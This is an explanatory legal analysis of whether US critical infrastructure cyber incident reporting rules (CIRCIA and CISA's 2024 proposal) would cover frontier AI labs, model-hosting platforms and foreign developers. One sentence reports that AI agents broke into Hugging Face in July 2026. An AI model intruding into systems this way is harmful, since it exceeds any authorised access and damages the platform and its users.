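# Whether frontier AI developers are covered by US critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting (CIRCIA)

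## What CIRCIA requires and where the rule stands

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a US law that will require many companies in critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, banking and communications, to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responsible for civilian cyber defence. Congress passed the law in March 2022 and left CISA to write the regulation defining who must report and what they must report. CISA published a draft (the proposed rule) on 4 April 2024 and sent a binding version (the final rule) to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Companies do not have to report under CIRCIA until the final rule takes effect.

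The statute, at sections 681 to 681g of title 6 of the U.S. Code, does not mention artificial intelligence. Whether it covers AI labs, the companies that develop frontier AI models, therefore depends on whether they fit its general categories. Much of the interest in the question comes from model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model. A thief who takes them gets the product of very expensive training for the cost of a break-in, and the developer cannot get the copy back. The thief can then strip out the safeguards and use the model where the developer cannot monitor it or shut it off.

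### Why Congress wanted reports

Before 2022, the federal government learned about most hacks of private companies only if the victims chose to report them. Some industries had their own reporting rules, but no federal statute or regulation required reporting across sectors, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *CISA announces proposed cyber incident reporting rule*. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces CIRCIA to two attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, intruders reached government agencies and large companies through a tampered software update. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a fuel line that supplies much of the US East Coast. The article adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fears of further attacks on American infrastructure. CIRCIA became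 law on 15 March 2022, three weeks after the invasion began, as part of that year's large spending act.

Congress designed CIRCIA more to get early warning of attacks than to find fault with the victims. Most of the tasks it gives CISA involve using the reports: looking for continuing threats, sharing anonymised technical indicators with other likely targets, tracking ransom payments, and publishing quarterly summaries. This purpose explains much of the rest of the law, including its generous protections for companies that report and its light treatment of those that do not.

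### The two clocks

A company subject to the law must report a covered incident within 72 hours after it "reasonably believes" the incident has occurred. If it discovers in June that attackers entered its network in January, it has 72 hours from the discovery. Reasonable belief does not require certainty, so the company cannot wait for its investigators to finish before reporting.

A company that pays a ransom after a ransomware attack must report the payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was too minor to need a report. A company that pays within the first 72 hours of a covered incident can file one report for both the incident and the payment.

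The first report need not be complete, because Congress asked for details only "to the extent applicable and available". These include the affected systems, the estimated dates, the weaknesses exploited, the defences in place at the time, and the categories of information accessed or acquired by an unauthorised person. An AI lab would presumably report stolen model weights in that last category. The company must then promptly send updates when it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. It must also preserve relevant data. A law firm, insurer or incident-response firm can file on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for reporting.

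### Two questions decide every case

CIRCIA requires a company to report a cyber incident only if the company is a covered entity and the event is a covered cyber incident. A covered entity is an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector that meets the criteria in CISA's rule. A covered cyber incident is a substantial cyber incident that a covered entity experiences and that meets the rule's criteria for reporting. An AI lab that is not a covered entity would therefore not have to report even the theft of its most valuable model under CIRCIA.

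The second definition depends on a third, that of a "cyber incident", which is an occurrence that actually jeopardises, without lawful authority, an information system or the information on it. Congress took a broader definition from elsewhere in federal law and removed occurrences that only imminently threaten a system. An attempted break-in that a company blocks before the intruder gets in is therefore not a cyber incident for this purpose.

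Congress wrote both main definitions by reference to a rule that CISA had not yet written. A covered entity is one "that satisfies the definition established by the Director in the final rule", so without a final rule, no AI lab or other organization is a covered entity. The statute still limits what CISA can change in the final rule.

| Matter | Fixed by the statute | Left to CISA's rule |
|---|---|---|
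| Who reports | Only entities in a critical infrastructure sector | Which entities within the sectors, and by what tests |
| Which incidents | Actual harm, a minimum level of impact, and two exclusions | Where the line falls at or above that minimum |
| First report | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from a ransom payment | The form and manner of filing |
| Updates | A duty to send them promptly | Deadlines, and what counts as substantially new |
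| Records | A duty to preserve relevant data | Which data, and for how long |
| Enforcement | Information request, subpoena, civil action | Detailed procedures, including any use of contracting penalties |
| Start | No date | The date on which the duties begin |

Congress told CISA to base its description of covered entities on three considerations: how disrupting or compromising an entity could affect national security, economic security or public health and safety; how likely a malicious actor, including a foreign country, is to target it; and how far damage or unauthorised access to it would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure. These considerations guide how CISA draws its categories, so a company isn't covered merely because all three apply strongly to it. An AI lab that seems an obvious target for foreign spies is covered only if it meets the tests in the rule.

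The minimum in the second row also limits CISA, which can set a higher threshold for reporting but not a lower one. A covered incident must involve a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious impact on operational safety, a disruption of business, or unauthorised access or disruption through a compromised supplier or hosting provider. CISA must also weigh the novelty of the attackers' tactics, the number of people affected, and the type, volume and sensitivity of the data. The two exclusions are for incidents caused in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner or operator, such as a commissioned security test, and for mere threats of disruption made to extort money.

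CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), broadly defines what the statute left open. It would cover any entity in a critical infrastructure sector if the entity exceeds the federal small business standard for its industry, along with others that qualify by what they do. It would also turn the statutory minimum for reportable incidents into a list of four impacts. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* reports an estimate of 316,244 covered entities across 16 sectors.

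The final rule may differ on all of this, and its text is not public. Wiley Rein (2026), in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, lists points that companies might still raise with the White House, including the scope of covered entities, the range of reportable incidents, record-keeping and reporting timelines. The timelines are less flexible than the other points because the statute bars CISA from requiring a report sooner than 72 hours or allowing longer than that for a first report. CISA can still adjust when updates are due and when the requirements take effect.

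CISA can later amend the final rule to change who is covered, provided that it first publishes a new proposal and takes comments. An AI lab left out of the first version could be covered by a later one, though this is unlikely to happen quickly given the four and a half years spent on the first.

### What the government may do with a report

CISA must make the information in a report available to other federal agencies as soon as possible, and within 24 hours of receiving it. The recipients are the departments responsible for the sectors concerned and any others that the President or a designee selects. Once the final rule takes effect, any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report from a company will have to pass it to CISA within 24 hours.

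A company may be able to skip the CIRCIA report if it already has to send another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe. This exception applies only if CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a working channel for sharing that information.

Congress gave companies some protection in return for reporting quickly. Federal agencies may use a report only for cybersecurity, identifying threats and vulnerabilities, responding to specific threats of death or serious harm, protecting minors, and investigating or prosecuting certain crimes, including those that arise from the incident itself. Prosecutors could therefore use a lab's report to pursue the person who stole its model weights. Regulators at any level of government may not use information obtained solely from a company's report to take action against it, unless they expressly accept CIRCIA reports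 as a way of meeting their own reporting rules.

Because the restriction covers only information obtained "solely" through the reports, a regulator that learns of the same breach from a newspaper or a customer can act on what it learned there. Agencies with authority over cybersecurity may also draw on the reports when they write new rules.

Reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and its state equivalents. Filing one does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, and nobody can sue a company for filing. Courts may not admit as evidence the report or any document the company created solely to prepare it. But server logs, internal messages and other records that would have existed anyway remain subject to discovery, and customers can still sue over the breach. CISA must anonymise the victim when it shares information from reports with infrastructure operators or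 the public. If a covered lab reported the theft of a model, several federal agencies would know by the next day, but the public might see only a quarterly total that includes the incident.

### What happens to a company that stays silent

Enforcement begins when CISA's director has reason to believe that a covered entity failed to report. Press coverage is enough, which matters for AI labs because their security problems tend to attract it. The director can then ask the company for information to establish whether a covered incident or ransom payment took place. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, the director may issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can bring a civil action in federal district court. The court may punish continued refusal as contempt.

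This enforcement is weak. The statute sets no fine for a late or missing report. A company could say nothing for months, answer CISA's first request within three days, and face no sanction under the enforcement section. Its answer would receive the same protections as a report filed on time. The director must also consider how hard it was for the company to tell that a covered incident had occurred, and whether it knew of CISA's reporting procedures. A sincere argument that the rule was unclear would therefore count in a company's favour, and AI labs might well have one.

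A company faces more pressure once CISA issues a subpoena. If the facts it gives up in response could support a regulatory enforcement action or a criminal prosecution, the CISA director may pass them to the relevant regulator or the Attorney General, who may use them for that purpose. A company that does not report and is subpoenaed therefore loses the most valuable protection that reporting would have given it. Congress also told CISA to write procedures for "other available enforcement mechanisms", including suspension and debarment, which bar a company from federal contracts. Such a bar could hurt a lab with large government customers far more than contempt proceedings would, but how readily CISA would use it depends on the final rule and on the political climate.

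The subpoena power also has a practical weakness, because Congress barred the director from delegating it. According to CyberScoop's page on CISA's acting director, *Nick Andersen*, the agency has had no Senate-confirmed director during President Trump's second term, and Trump's latest choice, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, could face resistance. An acting director can ordinarily use the powers of the office, but federal law limits how long anyone may serve in that role. When that time runs out, the subpoena power is more likely than most to become unavailable, since no deputy can use it on the director's behalf.

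### From proposal to White House review

Congress gave CISA two years from March 2022 to publish a proposed rule and a further 18 months to finish it. CISA narrowly missed the first deadline, submitting the proposal to the Federal Register, the government's official journal, in March 2024 and publishing it on 4 April. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported at the time that DHS planned to issue the final rule by October 2025. Comments closed on 3 July 2024, according to CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024). CISA says many commenters asked for a narrower scope, less burden and a closer fit with other federal reporting rules.

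The October 2025 deadline passed without a final rule. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) had already reported in August that the administration's regulatory agenda moved the rule to May 2026. Congress set no consequence for missing the deadline, and none followed.

In February 2026 CISA announced more public meetings, called town halls, for 9 March to 2 April. A lapse in DHS funding forced it to postpone them, and PwC noted CISA's warning that further lapses would probably delay the rule. CISA missed the May target. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports that CISA held the town halls in June, after the funding dispute ended. On 3 July the administration published an agenda with a September target. CISA could still open a new comment period, an option it had reserved, according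 to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026).

CISA instead sent the rule to the White House for review, where it arrived on 1 October 2026, according to the official list of regulations under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*. In late September, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, had said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the latest published report on the rule's progress, lists it as still pending on 10 November.

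Covington says such a review usually takes up to 90 days, so this one would end by 30 December 2026. Wiley Rein says the White House has cleared many final rules in a few weeks, so this review is already fairly slow. While it lasts, trade groups and companies, including AI labs, can request meetings to argue for changes.

Reporting would not become mandatory as soon as the rule is published. The original schedule had the rule due around October 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* projected that CISA would delay implementation until some time in 2026, to allow time for the procedure Congress can use to overturn new regulations. With a similar delay, a rule published at the end of 2026 would bring the first mandatory reports in 2027.

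### What binds an AI lab today

CIRCIA does not currently require any AI lab to report incidents. If intruders copied a lab's model weights today, the lab would have no obligation under this law to tell CISA, either within 72 hours or later. Mascellino reports that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. Reporting is voluntary for private companies, and CISA encourages all organisations to share information about incidents and unusual activity on its page *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*.

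A lab could easily report an incident voluntarily. On 9 November 2026 CISA announced a revised online reporting form. The form includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and it uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour, to describe what the attackers did. CISA did not say in the announcement whether the form will later be used for CIRCIA reports. In its 2024 notice about an earlier version, CISA described the form as separate from its work on the CIRCIA requirements.

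Section 681c of the statute lets any entity, covered or not, report voluntarily, and gives voluntary reports the same protections as mandatory ones. Congress delayed the reporting duties until the final rule but did not delay this section. The exemption from freedom of information requests expressly covers voluntary reports. Protection from lawsuits is less certain for a report filed now, because it depends on the report conforming to a rule that CISA has not yet issued. CISA also points companies to a separate programme, for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, that can protect their submissions from disclosure.

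The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a 2015 law on voluntary sharing of cyber threat information, also gives companies liability protection, but it may soon lapse. A stopgap measure keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035.

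## Whether AI labs meet the 2024 proposal's definition of a covered entity

Anthropic and OpenAI would almost certainly be covered entities if CISA adopted its 2024 proposal unchanged, mainly because they are large technology companies. Under § 226.2 of the draft regulation, an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector qualifies by its size (the size criterion) or by meeting one of 16 tests based on what it does (the sector criteria). Of these requirements, only being in a critical infrastructure sector comes from the statute, so the final rule may change the size and sector criteria.

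CISA does not mention AI developers in § 226.2 or in its explanation of the information technology and defence criteria. It wrote those criteria with software vendors, federal suppliers and military contractors in mind, so a lab's status depends on how well it fits those categories. CISA does say it could cover a company that holds sensitive intellectual property whose compromise could seriously harm national or economic security, even if a thief could not use that property to disrupt critical infrastructure. Model weights fit that description well, but the passage only illustrates CISA's reasoning and does not create a separate test for coverage.

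CISA estimates that the proposal would cover about 316,000 entities, which is under 1% of the roughly 35 million businesses and other organisations that CISA counts in the United States. CISA considered covering every entity in a sector but rejected the idea because tens of millions of organisations would then have had to report.

### Being in a critical infrastructure sector

AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and a lab fits most naturally under information technology.

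Under CIRCIA, a covered entity must be in a sector "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21", a 2013 order by President Obama. The directive lists the sectors without defining them, so CISA turned to the sector-specific plans, which councils of industry and government representatives wrote. Each plan has a broad profile of the organisations in its sector. The food and agriculture plan includes more than 935,000 restaurants and other food service establishments, and the health plan includes funeral homes.

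A company can therefore be in a sector without owning any critical infrastructure, which federal law defines as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Some commenters wanted CISA to cover only the owners and operators of such systems. CISA refused, arguing that Congress could have used that definition but chose a wider phrase. Under CISA's reading, Anthropic and OpenAI would be in a sector because they are information technology companies, which is easy to prove, even though it would be hard to prove that losing Claude or ChatGPT for a week would debilitate the country.

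CISA considers nearly every organisation to be part of a critical infrastructure sector. Its examples of organisations that generally are not include advertising firms, law firms, political parties and think tanks. A company that sells software to millions of people has little in common with any of these, though a lab that publishes research and sells nothing might compare itself to a think tank.

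The information technology plan, last issued in 2016, describes its sector by function. It lists six:

- IT products and services
- incident management
- domain name resolution
- identity management and related trust services
- internet-based content, information and communications services
- internet routing, access and connection

Anthropic and OpenAI clearly perform the first function, since they sell subscriptions, coding tools and access to their models for use in other companies' software. Their chatbots, which search the web and answer questions, also provide internet-based information. The functions are general enough to include language models, though nobody drafting the plan in 2016 had them in mind. CISA also treats cloud service providers as part of the IT sector. Its proposed definition of a cloud service provider covers any entity offering products or services related to cloud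 computing, which describes a lab that sells access to its models over the internet.

CISA expects most organisations to identify their sector easily. It advises any that are unsure to read the sector plan closest to their activities, then ask the agency if they are still unsure. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2024) called the definition of a covered entity "far from straightforward", because a company has to consult planning documents and consider its own size and more than a dozen criteria. A lab with commercial products can identify its sector easily, as CISA expects, but a lab that only does research could find this difficult.

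#### The directive that Congress cited

As PwC notes, the White House issued a National Security Memorandum on critical infrastructure in April 2024. The memorandum replaced Directive 21 and kept the same 16 sectors. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum and other infrastructure policies.

Replacing the 2013 directive with the 2024 memorandum makes little difference to AI labs, because both list information technology as a sector. Courts often read a law's reference to a specific document as meaning that document as it stood when Congress passed the law, which would fix the sector list in its 2013 form. If the reference instead extends to the directive's successors, the 2024 memorandum's list applies, and it is the same. The distinction would matter if a president added a sector for AI, because the 2013 list would not include it.

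#### When a company can skip the sector question

In its decision guide, CISA (2024) first asks whether an entity meets any of the sector criteria, whatever sector the entity thinks it belongs to. CISA also starts with these criteria in its *Covered Entity Fact Sheet*, then asks about sector membership and size. In the proposal, CISA explains that each sector criterion describes entities that are in a sector by definition, so a company that meets one can assume it meets the statute's requirement to be in a critical infrastructure sector.

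Only companies that meet just the size criterion therefore have to work out whether they are in a sector. But CISA cannot waive a requirement that Congress wrote, so a company that meets a sector criterion could still argue in court that it is not in any sector. A lab that supplies software to the government would be very unlikely to win that argument.

### The size criterion

CISA took its size criterion from the Small Business Administration (SBA), which decides which companies count as small for federal programmes. The SBA sets a ceiling for each industry, based on either annual revenue or number of employees. When CISA wrote the proposal, the revenue ceilings ranged from $2.25 million to $47 million and the employee ceilings from 100 to 1,500.

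A lab could plausibly classify itself in several ways. Software publishing has the highest revenue ceiling, and the law firm Venable (2024) gives the example that the proposal would cover every software publisher with more than $47 million in revenue. In the same SBA table, the ceiling was $40 million for computing infrastructure and hosting, and 1,000 employees for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences. The SBA reviews its figures every five years, and any revision would carry over to CIRCIA because § 226.2 refers to the SBA's regulations instead of stating its own numbers.

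Anthropic and OpenAI exceed all three ceilings, so the result is the same whichever of the three industries they belong to. Each took in billions of dollars in 2025 and employs well over 1,000 people. The SBA averages revenue over five years, which can understate a fast-growing company's size, but not by enough to bring either lab under a ceiling. Even a company with $1 billion of revenue in one year and none in the other four would average $200 million, more than four times the ceiling for software publishers.

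The SBA also counts the revenue and employees of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, including those abroad. A lab with 50 employees that belongs to a large group is therefore a large business for this purpose. CISA would also apply the size criterion to labs that are non-profits.

Several commenters objected that a company's size is a poor guide to its importance. CISA agreed that the two differ but kept the size criterion. It argued that incidents at large companies tend to have wider consequences, and that attackers target such companies more often. In Verizon's 2023 survey of breaches, organisations with more than 1,000 employees suffered 41% of the incidents for which the victim's size was known, although they make up less than 1% of American businesses. CISA also expects large companies to notice intrusions sooner and to report them more easily while still responding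 to them.

CISA added that an incident at a company that owns no critical infrastructure can still reveal methods that attackers will use elsewhere. That seems a good reason to include AI labs, because a foreign intelligence service that breaks into one may well use the same tools against a phone company or a utility.

CISA proposed that an organisation must report an incident if it was a covered entity at any point during that incident. A lab that was under the size ceiling when an intruder entered its network would therefore have to report if it had outgrown the ceiling by the time it found the intruder still there.

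### The information technology criteria

Large labs would need to meet a sector criterion only if CISA dropped the size criterion, but smaller developers might be covered only if they meet one. CISA proposed four sector criteria for information technology: supplying the federal government, selling software with certain kinds of access, supplying operational technology, and performing functions related to domain names. CISA explained that a single criterion would miss too many companies because the sector has hundreds of thousands of them and no easy way to divide them up.

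#### Supplying the federal government

An entity would qualify if it "knowingly provides or supports" information technology hardware, software, systems or services to the federal government, directly or through a reseller. CISA set no minimum contract value, so one agency's chatbot subscription seems to be enough.

A company that meets this test would have to report any covered incident, including one that affects no federal customer. If a lab supplied a chatbot to one agency and intruders then copied an unreleased model from its research servers, the lab would not be exempt from reporting the theft just because the agency never used that model.

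In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each made an agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and each offered its chatbot to federal civilian agencies for $1. CISA would cover a supplier under this test only while it continues to sell, provide or support the product or service. Whether the test covers Anthropic therefore depends on which federal customers it has at the time of an incident.

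The word "knowingly" leaves out some developers. CISA included it because a company may not know where its products end up, and gave a procurement contract as an example of evidence that a company does know. A lab that publishes its weights for anyone to download would usually not know that an agency was running them. A lab that sells through a cloud company would find it harder to say it didn't know if it has agreed to federal resale or helps the cloud company serve agencies.

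A harder problem is which legal entity counts as the supplier. The Pentagon made its 2025 agreement with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, a separate company within the OpenAI group. CISA proposed to cover a whole corporation, not just the part that meets a test. But it also defines an entity by its separate legal standing and treats a parent and its subsidiaries as distinct entities that may file a joint report. Under a strict reading, only the subsidiary might meet the test, and a theft from the parent's servers might not have to be reported. The better reading is probably that the parent also "supports" the service, since it develops and maintains the model. CISA did not discuss this arrangement, though many large contractors have a similar one.

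#### Selling software with privileged access

In 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, defined "critical software" to help the government secure the programs it buys. CISA copied the core of that definition into § 226.2. It would cover an entity that has developed, and continues to sell, license or maintain, software with at least one of these attributes:

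- It is designed to run with elevated privileges or to manage privileges.
- It has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources.
- It is designed to control access to data or to operational technology.
- It performs a function critical to trust, such as protecting a network.
- It operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

Software also qualifies if it directly depends on a component with one of these attributes.

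Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and computer-using agents can both naturally be described as having direct access to computing resources. Coding agents can run on a programmer's own machine, where they read and change files, execute commands and connect to the network. Computer-using agents go further and operate other programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, often while logged in as the user.

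This reading would also cover many ordinary programs that open files and use the network, even though CISA said it chose the definition to narrow the range of software developers it would cover. Agents also usually run with the user's normal permissions, not an administrator's. NIST's list of critical software categories includes operating systems, web browsers, identity systems and security tools, but not AI agents. CISA left that list out of the draft regulation, so a lab could cite it only as a guide to what the definition means.

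OpenAI may meet the definition more easily than Anthropic, because it released a web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, and browsers are on NIST's list. Whether Anthropic meets it depends more on its agents. Coverage is arguable for both, but a lab is more likely to be covered if a customer has given its agent administrator rights or access to production servers.

A model that only answers questions on a website is a weaker case for coverage, since it has no access to the customer's machine. The weights do nothing until a program loads them. The agent software that turns a model's output into commands is easier to classify.

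Read literally, the word "maintain" in § 226.2 would also bring in almost every serious AI developer. Any lab that writes its own software to manage its computing clusters has developed privileged software and continues to maintain it, even if nobody outside the company uses it. But CISA explains that the test is meant for entities in the business of providing critical software. NIST also excluded software used only for research or testing, a limit that CISA acknowledged but did not include in the draft. CISA could resolve the question with a short clarification in the final rule.

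#### Operational technology and domain names

CISA proposed to cover manufacturers, vendors and integrators of operational technology, which is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as factory equipment or a building's ventilation. A lab that only uses such systems in its data centres is a customer, so it would not meet this criterion. A lab that sells a model for controlling robots or industrial machinery might count as a vendor of a software component, so the criterion is more relevant to developers such as Google DeepMind than to companies whose models only write text and code.

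The domain name test covers organisations whose services help people find and reach websites. Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell such services, but large cloud companies do.

Most of the other sector criteria describe businesses unlike an AI lab. The manufacturing criterion, for example, covers makers of metals, machinery, electrical equipment and transport equipment. Computer chips belong to a different industry category, so a lab would not meet the criterion by making its own processors.

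### The defence contractor criterion

Under the defence test, CISA proposed to cover contractors and subcontractors of any size that must report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense under a particular clause of its procurement rules. A defence contract without that requirement would not satisfy the test. CISA wanted to keep receiving these companies' reports even if the department changed its requirements.

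The clause applies to contractors that handle covered defence information on their own unclassified systems. This is sensitive information such as controlled technical information and details of technology whose export could harm national security. The clause also covers contractors whose supplies or services the government has designated as critical to moving or sustaining the armed forces, such as airlift and logistics. A lab is much more likely to qualify because of the information it holds than because it provides such supplies or services.

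Whether a lab holds covered information depends largely on where the work takes place, so two labs with contracts of the same size could differ. If the military runs a lab's model entirely on government systems, the lab may never hold any. But a lab very likely does hold covered information if its engineers use controlled military documents to adapt a model on the company's own servers.

OpenAI's 2025 deal with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", which lets the Pentagon commission prototypes without following most of its usual procurement rules. The reporting clause does not automatically apply to such agreements, but the parties can include the same duty. CISA's wording seems broad enough to cover a lab that has accepted the clause this way, but not one that has negotiated a different reporting duty. Whether a large lab meets the defence test is therefore arguable, but this matters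 little while the size criterion and the federal supplier test remain.

### How five kinds of developer fare

A lab inside a cloud company is easier to classify than Anthropic or OpenAI. Google, for example, far exceeds the size ceilings, supplies the federal government, and makes a browser and operating systems. If the lab is a division of the company, it is part of the covered entity. If it is a separate subsidiary, it needs its own assessment, but it still counts as large under the SBA's affiliate rules.

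The proposal could miss a company with very valuable secrets, such as Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion with a few dozen employees and no product. As a research company it would fall far below the 1,000-employee ceiling. As a software publisher it might exceed the $47 million revenue ceiling without selling anything, because the SBA counts interest as revenue, and $2 billion in the bank at 4% earns $80 million a year. But the SBA assigns a company's industry based on its revenue, employees and costs, and for a lab like this most of those are in research. Its coverage would then depend on whether it supplied the government, sold privileged software or did sensitive defence work. A company that sells nothing is unlikely to do any of these, unless CISA applied the word "maintain" literally.

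CISA considered a specific test for platforms that host open source code, but left it out of the proposal and asked for comments on whether to add one. It also said that the federal supplier test would already cover a code repository that knows the government uses its services. That test might cover Hugging Face, the best-known platform for sharing AI models and code, which AI agents broke into in July 2026. NASA has published AI models there since 2023, so the company could hardly deny knowing that the government uses its services. It could still argue that letting an agency use a free public website is different from supplying the government. Hugging Face does not publish its accounts, but outside estimates suggest that its revenue exceeds the $40 million small-business ceiling for hosting companies.

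The main obstacle to covering a foreign lab is CISA's definition of an entity, which requires legal presence or standing in the United States. A Chinese or European company that serves American users entirely from abroad may have neither. If a foreign lab has an American subsidiary, the SBA's affiliate rules would count the whole group's revenue and employees, so even a small sales office could exceed the size ceiling and become a covered entity. The parent still would not clearly have to report a theft of model weights from servers in Paris or Hangzhou, because the subsidiary would not have experienced the incident.

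The table applies the 2024 text to each kind of developer. "Clear" means the developer meets the test on any ordinary reading, "arguable" means there is a serious case on both sides, and "doubtful" means the developer probably does not meet the test.

| Developer | In a sector | Size criterion | Information technology criteria | Defence criterion | Covered entity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large standalone lab (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Clear | Clear | Clear while it supplies the federal government; otherwise arguable, through its agents | Arguable | **Clear** |
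| Lab inside a cloud company (Google DeepMind) | Clear | Clear, counting affiliates | Clear for the parent | Arguable; depends on the group's contracts | **Clear** |
| Small, richly funded lab (Safe Superintelligence) | Arguable if it only does research | Doubtful | Doubtful without customers | Doubtful | **Doubtful** |
| Model-hosting platform (Hugging Face) | Clear | Arguable; accounts not public | Arguable, through known federal use | Doubtful | **Arguable** |
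| Foreign lab with US customers | Arguable; needs a US legal presence | Arguable for a US subsidiary | Doubtful without federal customers | Doubtful | **Doubtful**; arguable for a US subsidiary |

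## Whether a narrower final rule would still cover AI labs

Size is the clearest reason Anthropic and OpenAI qualify under the 2024 proposal, but many companies and trade groups want CISA to drop the size criterion. Both labs would probably still be covered without it, because they sell to the federal government. They would probably not be covered if CISA limited the rule to companies that run critical services, such as power grids and payment systems. Congress gave CISA enough discretion to choose either version.

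### The case for covering fewer companies

Commenters on the proposal worried about the number and range of companies it would cover, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, objects to the size criterion in particular in its letter *Re: Docket No. CISA–2022–0010*. Under that criterion, a large hotel chain would have to report an incident even if travellers could easily book rooms elsewhere. Congress also did not include size among the three considerations it told CISA to use when describing covered entities.

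Another complaint is the rule's cost, which CISA estimated in 2024 at $2.6 billion over 11 years, with industry bearing slightly more than half. Companies say they would have to write reports just when their security staff are busiest. CISA also has far fewer people to read those reports after Trump administration personnel cuts that CyberScoop's *Industry’s message on CIRCIA* describes as massive. If CISA receives more reports than it can analyse, it may miss important ones.

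Mondaq's *CISA Announces New CIRCIA Town Halls Focused on Scope and Burden* reports that the critics who called the proposal too broad included members of Congress responsible for CIRCIA. Their views matter politically, but a court would give them little weight, because judges rely on the text Congress passed rather than legislators' later accounts of what they meant. The House Appropriations Committee has also urged CISA to finish the rule promptly, according to CyberScoop.

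CISA's main argument for a broad rule is that it needs enough reports to see patterns. Congress told it to brief congressional leaders every month on trends in attacks, which would be hard with reports from only a few hundred companies. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, has said the rule will support "a robust national early warning capability". The need to see patterns is a good reason to collect reports widely, but it doesn't show that company size is the best way to choose who sends them.

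### What CISA asked in February 2026

In its notice *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026), CISA invited suggestions for "refining the scope and burden" of the proposed rule. It asked whether to have a size criterion, and about the companies that the rule would cover only because of their size.

CISA estimates that just over 30,000 companies, about 10% of the total, would be covered only because of their size, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). That is fewer than the complaints suggest, and dropping the size criterion would still leave roughly 285,000 covered entities. To cut the number much further, CISA would have to narrow the sector criteria too. A lab that no longer qualified by size would be covered only if it met one of those sector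 criteria.

Dropping the size criterion would also leave gaps in coverage. CISA proposed no sector criteria for commercial facilities, dams, or food and agriculture, and it asked what tests might replace size in those sectors. It also relied mainly on size to cover oil and gas companies. Information technology already has four sector criteria, so CISA did not need to ask about a replacement there.

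CISA also asked whether to add criteria for cloud service providers and managed service providers (companies that run computer systems for their customers) "utilizing open-source software", which could cover labs that a narrower rule would otherwise exclude. A lab that sells access to its models over the internet fits CISA's proposed definition of a cloud service provider, and AI labs rely heavily on open-source tools. Read literally, such a criterion would cover Anthropic and OpenAI regardless of their size or whether they had federal customers.

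CISA may have meant something narrower. Flaws in shared open-source components can expose thousands of companies at once, as one in Log4j, a small logging program, did in 2021. CISA also asked about reporting criteria for open-source code and code repositories. Such criteria would matter more to a platform such as Hugging Face than to a lab that keeps its weights private.

Lawyers disagree about what the notice means for the final rule. The Mondaq article treats it as a sign that the rule could narrow. Covington, writing after the town halls, expected the requirements to stay much the same. CISA's questions are weak evidence either way, because an agency that expects a lawsuit has reason to ask about alternatives even if it plans to reject them.

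### What industry said at the June town halls

CISA gave the information technology sector less time to speak than it had first planned. In February it scheduled a two-hour session for information technology and defence alone. The revised schedule, published in May, put both into a four-hour session on 18 June with six other sectors, including energy, financial services, chemicals and nuclear power. CISA had asked speakers to keep to three minutes each.

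Speakers at the four town halls mostly wanted fewer companies covered. "The rule includes too many companies," said Grant MacIntyre of the Auto Care Association, according to transcripts quoted by CyberScoop. Two groups representing parts of the insurance industry wanted to be left out altogether. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted CISA to cover only nuclear companies that already report cyber incidents to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Douglas Leigh of the Alliance for Chemical Distribution objected that the size criterion does not protect small businesses, because a company can qualify by either size or sector.

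Many speakers urged CISA to drop the size criterion, according to Covington. CISA's officials made no commitment but repeatedly asked for specific wording and objective tests, which suggests that groups that proposed a workable alternative had a better chance of changing the rule than those that only complained about its breadth.

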